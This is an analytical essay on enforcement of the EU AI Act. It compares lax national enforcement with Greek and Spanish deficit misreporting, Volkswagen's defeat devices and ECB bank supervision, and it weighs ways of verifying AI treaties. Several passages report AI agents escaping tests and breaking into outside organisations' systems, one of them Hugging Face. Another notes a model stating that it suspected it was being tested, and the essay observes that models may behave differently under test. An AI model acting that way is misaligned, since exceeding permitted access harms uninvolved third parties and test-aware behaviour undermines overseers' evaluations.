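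A place can lose jobs by enforcing rules strictly. Michael Greenstone compared American counties that failed to meet federal air-quality standards, and so faced stricter regulation, with counties that met them. Over 15 years the first group lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the second. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties rather than disappearing, which is the gain a member with lax enforcement hopes for. But Josh Ederington, Arik Levinson and Jenny Minier found in 2005 that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tended to be the hardest to move, so a company may find that leaving a strict country costs more than complying.

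### Uneven enforcement of the AI Act

EU members had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce their share of the AI Act. Each country needs a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale and can impose fines, and a notifying authority, which appoints the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of their plans, reports that most countries were behind schedule a week before the deadline. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the European Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026.

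The tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu gave this count on 17 June 2026:

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both types of authority named | 9 |
| One named, or plans announced or before parliament | 12 |
| Neither named | 6 |

Denmark shows how hard such a list is to interpret. In 2025 it was among the first countries to pass a law naming authorities for the Act's banned practices. But when the transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, it had not decided who would supervise them. The government's bill had lapsed because of the March election, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council objected that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to file a complaint.

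The Danish employers' association Dansk Industri criticised the gap because companies had to follow the new rules with no authority to advise them. Firms that intend to comply may prefer a competent regulator to an absent one. A government that hopes to attract AI companies by neglecting its regulator could therefore deter some of them.

Countries that have named authorities have also organised them differently. Ireland divided the work among 15 existing bodies in 2025, while Spain created a dedicated AI agency. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the Commission originally expected each country to need between 1 and 25 extra staff, though an authority with one extra employee could do little to enforce the rules.

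There is much less evidence of how these authorities have used their powers. The rules for high-risk systems, which will create most of their work, do not apply until December 2027. There seems to be no public count of inspections or fines under the Act that would allow a fair comparison between countries. It is therefore too early to tell whether some countries treat breaches more leniently than others, although differences in their preparation are already visible.

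### What a company has to move

The Commission's staffing estimate suggests that governments save very little by being lax. Even 25 employees at €100,000 each would cost €2.5 million a year. If lax enforcement brings a national government a large gain, most of it must come through companies, and that depends on what determines which enforcer a company falls under.

Suppose an AI company sells equally in ten countries with the same law. Nine enforce it strictly and one does not. Full compliance costs the company 10 units a year. Moving its laboratory to the lax country would cost the equivalent of 6 units a year, and moving only its legal base would cost 1.

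| What decides which country enforces | What the company must move | Saving | Cost of moving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sells the product | Nothing it moves helps | 0 | 1 or 6 | −1 or −6 |
| Where it develops the product | Laboratory | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Where it has its legal base, or which country approves the product | Legal base or application | 10 | At most 1 | At least 9 |

In the first row, the company could sell a cheaper version that breaks the rules in the lax country, but it doesn't have to move there to do so. In the last row, one lax government can free the company from the rules in all ten countries, so lax enforcement is worth the most to the company and therefore to that government.

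Most of the AI Act belongs in the first row. It covers systems sold or used in the EU wherever their developers are based, and a national authority can act against a system on sale in its own country. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a developer of such models would gain nothing under those rules by moving from Paris to a country with laxer enforcement.

Which country's copyright law applies often depends on where a product is developed. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and then let Europeans search them. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped a claim in a London court that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training a model on Getty's pictures, because Getty lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Developers could just as easily avoid a safety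 rule that applied only to training or testing inside a country's borders.

For some products, such as many medical devices that contain AI, the AI Act relies on a certificate from an independent assessor, called a notified body. Manufacturers can choose a notified body in any member state, and its certificate is valid throughout the Union. Europe has regulated medical devices this way for decades. In 2012 reporters for the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an artificial hip with the same faults as one that had been withdrawn, and found notified bodies willing to certify it. The EU has since tightened its supervision of these bodies, but a country that supervises them loosely could still attract business from manufacturers based elsewhere.

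Even when a rule applies wherever a product is sold, regulators need something to enforce it against, such as a company's local offices or customers. Authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million for collecting photographs of their residents. Clearview has no office in the EU and appears to have paid none of these fines. A large AI developer with European offices and customers would have much more to lose by ignoring a fine.

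### What compliance costs

In 2021 the Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. A supporting study led by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, estimated that a company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it.

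These figures predate the final Act and its 2026 amendments, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that a small company with one product has the strongest reason to look for a lenient enforcer, though it is also the least able to pay for a move. For a developer with revenue over $500 million, the threshold in the American state laws, even €1 million a year is a minor expense.

Waiting for approval could cost a large developer far more than the paperwork does. If a new model brings in $6 billion a year, each month of delay postpones $500 million in sales, some of which a rival may take permanently. A regulator who approves quickly, or never asks for a test, could therefore be worth a lot to a company even if the written requirements are cheap to meet.

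Customers lose from delay too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about a month. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, and that more people used tools that hide their location. Every other EU country had the same data protection law but left ChatGPT running, and so avoided this disruption, though it was small.

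### What AI companies have done so far

UNU's Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers may move to places with fewer safety requirements, but gives no examples. Lancieri and colleagues think companies relatively rarely move to avoid regulation, partly because governments can extend their laws to cover activities abroad.

The clearest case involves self-driving cars. In December 2016 Uber began testing them in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor publicly welcomed the company. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Uber moved because California could enforce its rules only on cars tested there. But Arizona had looser rules as well as looser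 enforcement, so Uber was not choosing between two enforcers of the same standard.

OpenAI's move to Dublin is closer to that. When Italy acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI had no base in the EU, so each national authority could bring its own case under the GDPR. In February 2024 an Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, which made Ireland's data protection authority the lead one. OpenAI moved a legal responsibility rather than its researchers, as the example above would predict. The move does not show that OpenAI wanted a lenient authority, because it had other reasons to choose Dublin and any base in the EU would have spared it from dealing with every authority separately.

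Threats to leave are more common than departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety law, SB 1047, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by the German initiative appliedAI and its partners, 16 per cent said they were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. A company loses nothing by saying it might leave, and saying so may help to weaken a law that has not yet passed.

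Companies have delayed releases much more readily. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish Data Protection Commission said it had not received enough information, and released it a month later. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the commission asked it to delay training models on Europeans' posts. The assistant arrived the following March with fewer features. The commission has a reputation for leniency, yet it was responsible for two of the best-known delays, and neither company left Ireland because of them. In 2025 the commission also opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data to train AI.

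None of these cases shows an AI company moving from a strict enforcer to a lenient one under the same safety rules. This is weak evidence that lax enforcement doesn't benefit a government, because so few of those rules are in force. Still, it suggests that lax enforcement alone probably wouldn't attract AI laboratories. It may be more useful for keeping companies that are already there, an effect that relocation figures wouldn't show.

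### Who bears the harm

A government gains more from lax enforcement when other countries bear the damage. As a rough measure, 61 per cent of the cross-border complaints for which Ireland was the lead authority by April 2023 had come from an authority in another country, so when Ireland was slow, most of those waiting had complained in other countries. The victim of the Uber crash, by contrast, was in Arizona, so the state that had welcomed the company had to deal with the consequences. It suspended Uber's tests within days.

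AI systems can also harm people who are neither customers nor users. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes the incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. The companies affected had no part in the tests. Nothing indicates that lax enforcement caused these incidents, but a government's decision about how closely to check such tests also affects potential victims in other countries.

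Measuring what a lax government gains would require information that mostly does not exist yet. Researchers would need to know how many high-risk systems each authority was responsible for, how many it inspected, and how it responded to similar breaches by domestic and foreign companies. They would also need records from before enforcement began of where companies had their legal bases and laboratories and which notified bodies they used, to see which ones later moved or switched. They could use release dates in each country to check whether countries with lenient regulators got products sooner. Incident reports would have to record where the victims lived as well as where the developer was based.

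The best evidence would come from authorities in two countries independently examining the same AI system, in an arrangement like the American bank rotation. Without that, researchers could compare companies before and after December 2027, when the rules for high-risk uses take effect. The Act's public database of these systems is supposed to list each provider's address and the countries where it sells the system. If addresses and certificates shift towards countries with few inspectors while sales stay where they were, lax enforcement will have brought those countries some business. Researchers would then need tax and employment records to judge whether that business was worth having.

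## Can other governments tell who is lax?

Before members can fine a lax government or close their markets to it, they have to establish that it has been lax. Some EU governments misled their partners about their budget deficits for years, even though each government reports a single figure that everyone can compare with the limit. AI safety can rarely be measured by one figure, so lax enforcement of AI standards should be harder to prove.

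### Greece's deficits

In spring 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5.0 per cent of GDP for 2008, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, accepted the figure. In October Greece raised it to 7.7 per cent and raised its planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) found that officials had submitted incorrect data and sometimes passed figures on by phone with no written record. The statistics service was not independent of the finance ministry.

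The Commission attributed part of the 2009 increase to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year, so Greece had not hidden all of it. *The Greek data crises* reports that later corrections raised the 2009 deficit to 15.4 per cent.

Eurostat had suspected Greece for years. In 2004 it found that Greece had misreported its finances on 11 issues. It then visited the country ten times and formally questioned its figures five times. But Eurostat had no power to audit the accounts, and the rules assumed that governments would report in good faith. It could show that something was wrong but could not find out the true figure.

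### Deficits that don't count as deficits

A government can also keep borrowing out of its official deficit without reporting anything false. Suppose a state railway loses €1 billion. If the government covers the loss with a grant, its deficit rises by €1 billion. If it borrows the money to buy new shares in the railway, and says it expects a commercial return, its debt rises by the same amount but its deficit doesn't. Economists call the gap a stock-flow adjustment:

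adjustment = this year's debt − last year's debt − this year's deficit.

Ordinary transactions also produce gaps, but these should mostly cancel out over time. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, found that the gaps in EU countries did not cancel out, averaging 1.56 per cent of GDP a year from 1981 to 2003. By 2003 Greece owed 43 per cent of GDP more than its past deficits implied. Finland owed 64 per cent of GDP more, but it had used budget surpluses to buy assets instead of repaying debt, so a large gap does not prove that a government cheated. It is more telling that, once the Pact applied, governments that reported smaller deficits tended to have larger gaps. This pattern was strongest in recessions, when real cuts would have hurt most.

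Openness seems to limit such tricks. Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2012), in *Moral Hazard in an Economic Union*, found that the deficit limit, elections and economic downturns all encouraged creative accounting between 1990 and 2007, but that these effects largely disappeared in countries with transparent budgets. Alt and colleagues also cite Vincent Koen and Paul van den Noord, who counted 206 one-off measures, accounting tricks and classification errors in 15 EU countries between 1993 and 2003, about a quarter of them in Greece. Some were legitimate, such as tax amnesties, which improve a deficit for one year only.

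### Two fines for false figures

After the Greek crisis, governments gave Eurostat the audit powers it had lacked. Since December 2011, ministers have also been able to fine a euro country that misreports its deficit or debt deliberately or through serious negligence. They fined Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018. The amounts below come from the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision imposing a fine on Spain* (2015) and its *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818* (2018) on Austria.

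| | Spain | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| What the figures left out | Health spending in the Valencia region | Debt in the state of Salzburg |
| Size of the correction | €1,893 million | €1,192 million |
| Starting point for the fine (5% of the correction) | €94.65 million | €59.6 million |
| Final fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |

Valencia's audit office had left unpaid health bills out of the region's accounts for years, despite annual warnings from the regional court of auditors. The bills came to light in 2012, when the central government offered to pay the regions' overdue debts. Savage and Howarth (2018), in *Enforcing the European Semester*, explain that Valencia had to submit its invoices to get the money. Spain then told Eurostat about the bills, roughly seven weeks after sending it the false figures.

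In Salzburg, speculation by an official cost the state about €500 million in losses and tax arrears, according to Daily Sabah's *Austria's Salzburg to pay EU $31M in fines over finance scandal* (2018). Austria's statistics office knew by December 2012 that the state's accounts might be wrong, but waited ten months to tell Eurostat. The Commission recommended a fine of €29.8 million, and ministers reduced it by a tenth.

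Ministers voted for both fines even though they have never fined a country for its deficit. It probably helped that the fines were small. When ministers considered penalising Spain's deficit in 2016, the standard fine was €2,162 million, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2016). That is 114 times what Spain paid for the false figures. Regional offices were responsible for the false figures, so ministers could punish the country without accusing a colleague of lying. Spain's finance ministry ordered Valencia to pay. The main economic argument for leniency also didn't apply, because reporting accounts honestly doesn't make a recession worse.

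The offence was also easier to prove. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (2017) rejected Spain's challenge to its fine. The judges said the Council had to establish that Spain had misrepresented data about its deficit or debt, and had done so deliberately or through serious negligence. The Council did not have to show that the false figures had disrupted EU supervision. Spain did not dispute the facts, and its cooperation could reduce the fine but not excuse the breach. Savage and Howarth describe Valencia's under-reporting as intentional, but the Council found only serious negligence, which was enough to fine Spain.

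A Eurostat official told Savage and Howarth that after the Valencia case, member states became much more cooperative about sharing data, even confidential data, with statistical offices. But both fines began with information that reached Eurostat from the country itself, so they are little evidence of whether Eurostat can catch a government that doesn't disclose its problems.

Eurostat also wanted similar powers over the data the EU uses to spot wider economic imbalances, such as unsustainable foreign debts, but governments refused. The European Central Bank objected because it oversees some of those data. Governments resisted mostly because officials weigh many indicators before opening an imbalance case, and with no single decisive number, ministers saw less reason for intrusive audits. Governments could object to AI safety audits for the same reason.

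### Diesel cars that recognised the test

The diesel scandal involved a common standard with an exact limit, which national authorities enforced. EU law capped the nitrogen oxides a diesel car could emit. A manufacturer could ask any member state's approval authority to certify a new model, and the certificate was valid throughout the EU. In the emissions test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognised this pattern and reduced the emission controls on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 8.5 million in Europe.

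American researchers and regulators, rather than any European approval authority, exposed the fraud. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW generally met it. Californian and federal regulators pressed Volkswagen for an explanation until it admitted the deception in September 2015.

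In 2011 the European Commission's research centre had already reported that diesel cars on the road emitted on average two to four times as much nitrogen oxide as the limit allowed. But the limit applied only in laboratory tests, so high emissions on the road did not prove a breach. EU law banned "defeat devices" that weakened emission controls in normal driving, but it made an exception for protecting the engine, which many manufacturers interpreted broadly.

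That exception also made it hard for one government to accuse another. In 2016 Germany complained that some Fiat cars reduced their emission controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the test lasts. Italy, which had approved the cars, replied that this protected the engine. The Commission tried to mediate and then opened legal proceedings against Italy in May 2017.

In December 2016, the European Commission opened proceedings against seven countries. It accused the Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania of failing to put proper penalties into national law. Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom had penalties but had not applied them to Volkswagen. Anyone can look up whether a statute contains a penalty, but proving that a government should have used it requires evidence about the company, what the authority knew and what else the authority might reasonably have done.

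The EU then changed the test and the supervision. Since September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on real roads. Under a regulation that has applied since September 2020, each country must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, so a country with 2.8 million registrations has to test 70. The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also periodically assesses the national authorities. Manufacturers can still choose where to seek approval, but the Commission can now act against a car without first proving that an authority was lax.

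### When the law requires "appropriate" measures

An inspector can compare a car's exhaust with a limit in milligrams, but many AI rules contain no such limit. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act requires high-risk systems to use data with "appropriate statistical properties" and to let people oversee them "effectively". Such vague wording causes honest disagreements and also gives a lax authority an excuse for doing nothing.

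Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. Pouget and Zuhdi compare AI with medical tests for diseases such as HIV, for which the Commission has specified how many experiments to run, who should perform the test and what results count as a pass. AI standards were much vaguer in March 2024, when Pouget and Zuhdi were writing. The Commission's research centre had examined eight promising ones and rated them all middling or poor for maturity and detail.

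Part of the difficulty is political, because the European standards bodies did not think they had the authority to decide how much discrimination was acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission set thresholds itself. It could, for example, require further investigation if a system that evaluates job performance consistently scored one group 20 per cent below another, with a lower threshold for access to medical care.

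The technical difficulty may last longer. Engineers can check ordinary software component by component, but they have to judge most machine-learning systems by testing how they behave. For this reason, an international standard on safety-critical software recommends against using AI in such software at all.

As of October 2026, the only harmonised standard under the AI Act covers quality management, according to the European Parliament. It can help an auditor check whether a company has assigned responsibilities and written procedures, but a company can follow its procedures and still sell a biased system. General-purpose models have no harmonised standard, so another government that suspected the AI Office of leniency would have no agreed technical test to support its complaint.

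### Telling a careless company from a careless government

To show that a government is lax, outsiders need to see how it behaves across many cases. Even when a company has clearly broken the rules, its government may not be at fault, because the authority may not have known about the breach or may still be investigating it.

Suppose three countries each have 1,000 high-risk AI systems, a fifth of which break the rules. Each country's authority inspects a random sample and identifies every breach in it.

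| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems inspected | 500 | 20 | 500 |
| Breaches found | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| Breaches corrected | 90 | 4 | 10 |
| Share of known breaches corrected | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Breaches left uncorrected | 110 | 196 | 190 |

B has the best record on the breaches it knows about, but it leaves the most breaches uncorrected because it rarely inspects. C inspects as often as A but lets most offenders off. An outsider who saw only the number of corrections would rank C above B, although the two protect people about equally badly. Real inspectors also target companies they suspect, so nobody could reliably work out the total number of breaches from what inspections find.

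Outsiders would need several measures, because each can mislead by itself:

| What outsiders could count | Why the figure might mislead |
|---|---|
| Technical staff for every 100 high-risk systems | The staff may spend their time on other laws |
| Inspections, and the share that included testing | An authority can inspect many simple systems and avoid difficult ones |
| Incident reports | A low number may mean safe products or companies that don't report |
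| Time from a report to a decision | An authority can decide quickly by dismissing complaints |
| Penalties imposed and collected | Companies may be complying, or courts may be holding up the fines |

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires member states to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' money and staff, and every year on the fines they have imposed. Governments outside the EU may never see these reports. Member states also compile the figures themselves, as Greece did with its deficits. An authority that knows how others will judge it may also work towards the measure, much as governments' budget shortfalls clustered around the margin the Commission tolerated.

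Independent evaluators can check such figures against actual cases. In the money-laundering evaluations, many more countries had adopted the required laws than applied them effectively, which reading the statutes alone would not have shown. For AI, members could also send the same faulty product to several authorities and compare the responses, as the reporters did with their fake hip implant. Because every authority would have examined the same product, a lax one couldn't blame its results on an unusual set of companies.

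### Assessors inside the AI companies

Other governments could learn more if independent experts worked inside the companies. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to examiners based permanently at a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

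In mid-November OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) each conduct assessments within an agreed scope. They publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

After examining internal data, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outsiders relying on that report would have missed this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it.

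These assessors examine companies, not regulators, but their work could still expose a lax regulator if they published evidence of a serious breach and the regulator did nothing. The arrangements are voluntary, however, so a developer with more to hide could refuse to have assessors. Developers can't lawfully opt out of the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

### Verifying an agreement between rivals

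Countries that distrust one another would want stronger evidence than a company's chosen assessor can give. Most proposals for AI treaties start with computing power, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Advanced chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, which makes them easier to track than software. The proposals would regulate models trained with more than a threshold number of operations, which varies by proposal from 10^21 to 10^25.

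Inspectors can estimate the computing used for a model from its size. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) and each token (a word or part of one) that it processes. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 operations.

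Other governments can also use the number and speed of a developer's chips to estimate how much computation it could have done. If 20,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed, they perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days. A developer that claimed to have trained only small models would have to explain how it had used such a data centre during that time.

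Power bills and chip records show how much computing took place, but not whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, so heavy use might have a good explanation. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then repeat selected parts of the training and check whether the results matched the developer's account.

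Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips were doing forbidden work, and inspectors could always recognise it, a sample of about 300 would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip. Even repeated inspections wouldn't reveal a secret data centre that a government kept off the register, because the samples would include only registered chips.

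Researchers favour several overlapping checks because a government that fooled one might still fail another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. But at the time, many of the devices did not exist or had not been tested against determined cheating.

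Threshold rules also lose accuracy as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal for officials to revise the threshold as often as every couple of months.

Governments could instead test the models together. Government AI institutes from several countries have run joint tests since 2024, partly to see whether they get the same results. But small changes to a prompt's wording can noticeably affect a model's score, and Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as the diesel software did. In some of Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included statements that it thought it was being tested.

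These weaknesses make it hard to prove that another government's testers were lax. If they report that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, that may be true, or they may not have tried hard enough. A high score on biology questions can also mislead, since the model may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners can complete dangerous tasks with a model's help.

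Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to show that a model is safe. Other governments could then object to missing evidence without proving that the model was dangerous. Governments would still have to agree on how much evidence was enough. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

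### What stays hidden

Some laxity leaves no record. An official who notices a breach may settle it in a phone call or decide not to open a file, so even an honest count of cases would miss it. Victims may not know they have grounds to complain. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely learns how the software scored other people. If nobody reports an incident, outsiders can't tell that the authority should have investigated.

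Developers also use their most advanced models internally before release, sometimes without the public knowing they exist. An importing country can test the version on sale, but not earlier versions or systems the developer never sells. Military AI is even harder to check. Few governments would let a rival inspect theirs, and the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

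A government's motives are hard to observe because an authority that lacks staff and one that is protecting local companies can produce the same figures. Partners could learn something by offering free training or inspectors. A government that wanted to enforce the rules but lacked experts would have a good reason to accept. A refusal would look suspicious, though the government might only fear that foreign inspectors would learn its companies' secrets.

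## Which enforcement mechanisms could work for AI

Outsiders will often struggle to prove that a government is lax, so the most promising mechanisms either need little proof or give governments few chances to let one another off. The evidence on budgets, banks, data protection and cars suggests four questions to ask about any of them:

1. Can anyone show the breach? Ministers fined Spain for false figures after Spain had accepted the facts.
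2. Who must decide to act? No government has paid a fine for its deficit, because first ministers and then the Commission held back.
3. Does the penalty hurt a large member? A country that hosts the leading AI developers has less to fear from its partners than they have from it.
4. Can exceptions swallow the rule? Bulgaria's deficit of 3.5 per cent counted as compliant in 2025 because part of it paid for defence.

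The answers depend on a member's size, so suppose the members in the ten-member example differ in size. Nine are small and gain 6 each from turning lax, as before. The tenth hosts ten times as much of the AI industry as each of the others and gains 60. Monitors detect half of all laxity. The other members always punish a small member that is caught, but punish the large one only a fifth of the times it is caught. A small member that turns lax therefore has a 0.5 chance of a penalty, while the large one has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance.

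To cancel the gain, a fine has to be 6/0.5 = 12 for a small member and 60/0.1 = 600 for the large one. Relative to the size of its industry, the large member's fine has to be five times as heavy, and its partners are less willing to impose it.

### What changed when the ECB took over large banks

A central enforcer supervises companies itself, so a government cannot be lax with them. Euro-area banking is a good test of whether this works. Until 2014 each country supervised its own banks under largely common rules. European Central Bank (ECB) Banking Supervision acknowledges that countries could, in principle, apply those rules in ways that favoured their own banks or financial centres. In November 2014 the ECB took over the supervision of about 130 banks, mostly those with more than €30 billion in assets. Smaller banks stayed with national supervisors, and both groups remained under the same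 rules.

*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) uses German loan records to study the change. Many banks use their own models to give each loan a risk weight, which determines how much capital they must hold against it. The supervisor approves the models and has a lot of discretion. If the capital requirement is 10.5 per cent, a €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50 per cent requires 100 × 0.5 × 0.105 = €5.25 million of capital. If the supervisor accepts a weight of 43 per cent instead, the bank needs about €0.7 million less capital.

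Many firms borrow from several banks, so the researchers could compare the risk weights different banks gave the same firm. Before the move, the large banks' weights were 8.2 percentage points lower than the small banks', even though the large banks lost more on those loans. After the move, the large banks' weights rose by about 7 points relative to the others', and the bias in their favour disappeared. National supervisors had not been similarly lenient with banks making heavy losses, so favouritism towards large banks explains the gap better than sympathy for weak ones.

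Large banks differ from small ones in other ways, so Haselmann and colleagues also compared banks of similar size. The ECB supervises each bank through a joint team that includes national staff, and the banks with fewer domestic supervisors on their teams reported higher risk weights.

Central supervision also had drawbacks. The ECB seems to have known less about the banks than national supervisors did. ECB-supervised banks' models became worse at predicting which safer loans would default. These banks also cut their lending to a given firm by about 10 per cent more than other banks did, and riskier lending shifted to the smaller banks. Firms that had relied on the large banks had lower sales and employment. The large banks may have benefited, though. Raunig and Sigmund found in *Restoring Confidence in Systemically Important Banks* that ECB supervision raised the banks' returns, mainly by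 restoring confidence that they were sound.

A central AI enforcer would probably be stricter with large developers than their home governments would be, but some risky work might move outside its authority. This could happen under EU law, where the AI Office supervises chatbots made by the developer of the underlying model, but national authorities supervise most tools that independent companies build on the same model. A developer could leave the riskiest uses to those companies.

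Suppose nine-tenths of the large member's gain in the example comes from frontier developers. Once a central body supervises those developers, the gain falls from 60 to 6. A small member with no frontier developers still gains 6, all from companies it supervises itself. Unlike most penalties, central enforcement therefore restrains the large member most, provided that member accepts it.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

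On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained three main powers over developers of general-purpose models: it can demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to its source code if necessary), and require changes. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as steps on a ladder. In the most serious cases, the Office can have a model withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including when a developer ignores a formal demand for information or refuses access to a model. The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding and close the matter, as it does in competition cases.

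The fine may not be the strongest of these powers, because an order that lasted several months could cost a developer more, even though Europe is only part of its market. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would pay a fine of at most $300 million, while a single month's delay in the earlier example postponed $500 million in sales.

The Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other counts differ slightly. A Commission official said that 38 of the Office's 145 staff worked on AI safety and 34 on compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), while Agence Europe counts 40 of 140 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts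 for 2027. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office prefers to start with persuasion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when these are not enough. Even so, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of customers. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.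 If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and can fine the company if it does not answer that one either.

The first difficult cases concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during the summer of 2026. One of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By 24 November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies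 had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), but the cases had not moved beyond questions.

Slow progress does not yet mean that the European Commission is being lenient. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a first fine, of €120 million. It can also use that law against AI products. In January 2026 it opened another investigation into X over sexualised images made with the company's Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

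The agent cases could instead fail because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption puts the tests out of the Office's reach. But the Commission could argue that developers of the most powerful models must control the risks from those models wherever those risks arise. If the lawyers are right, the central enforcer has no authority over pre-market testing, when developers know least about what a model will do.

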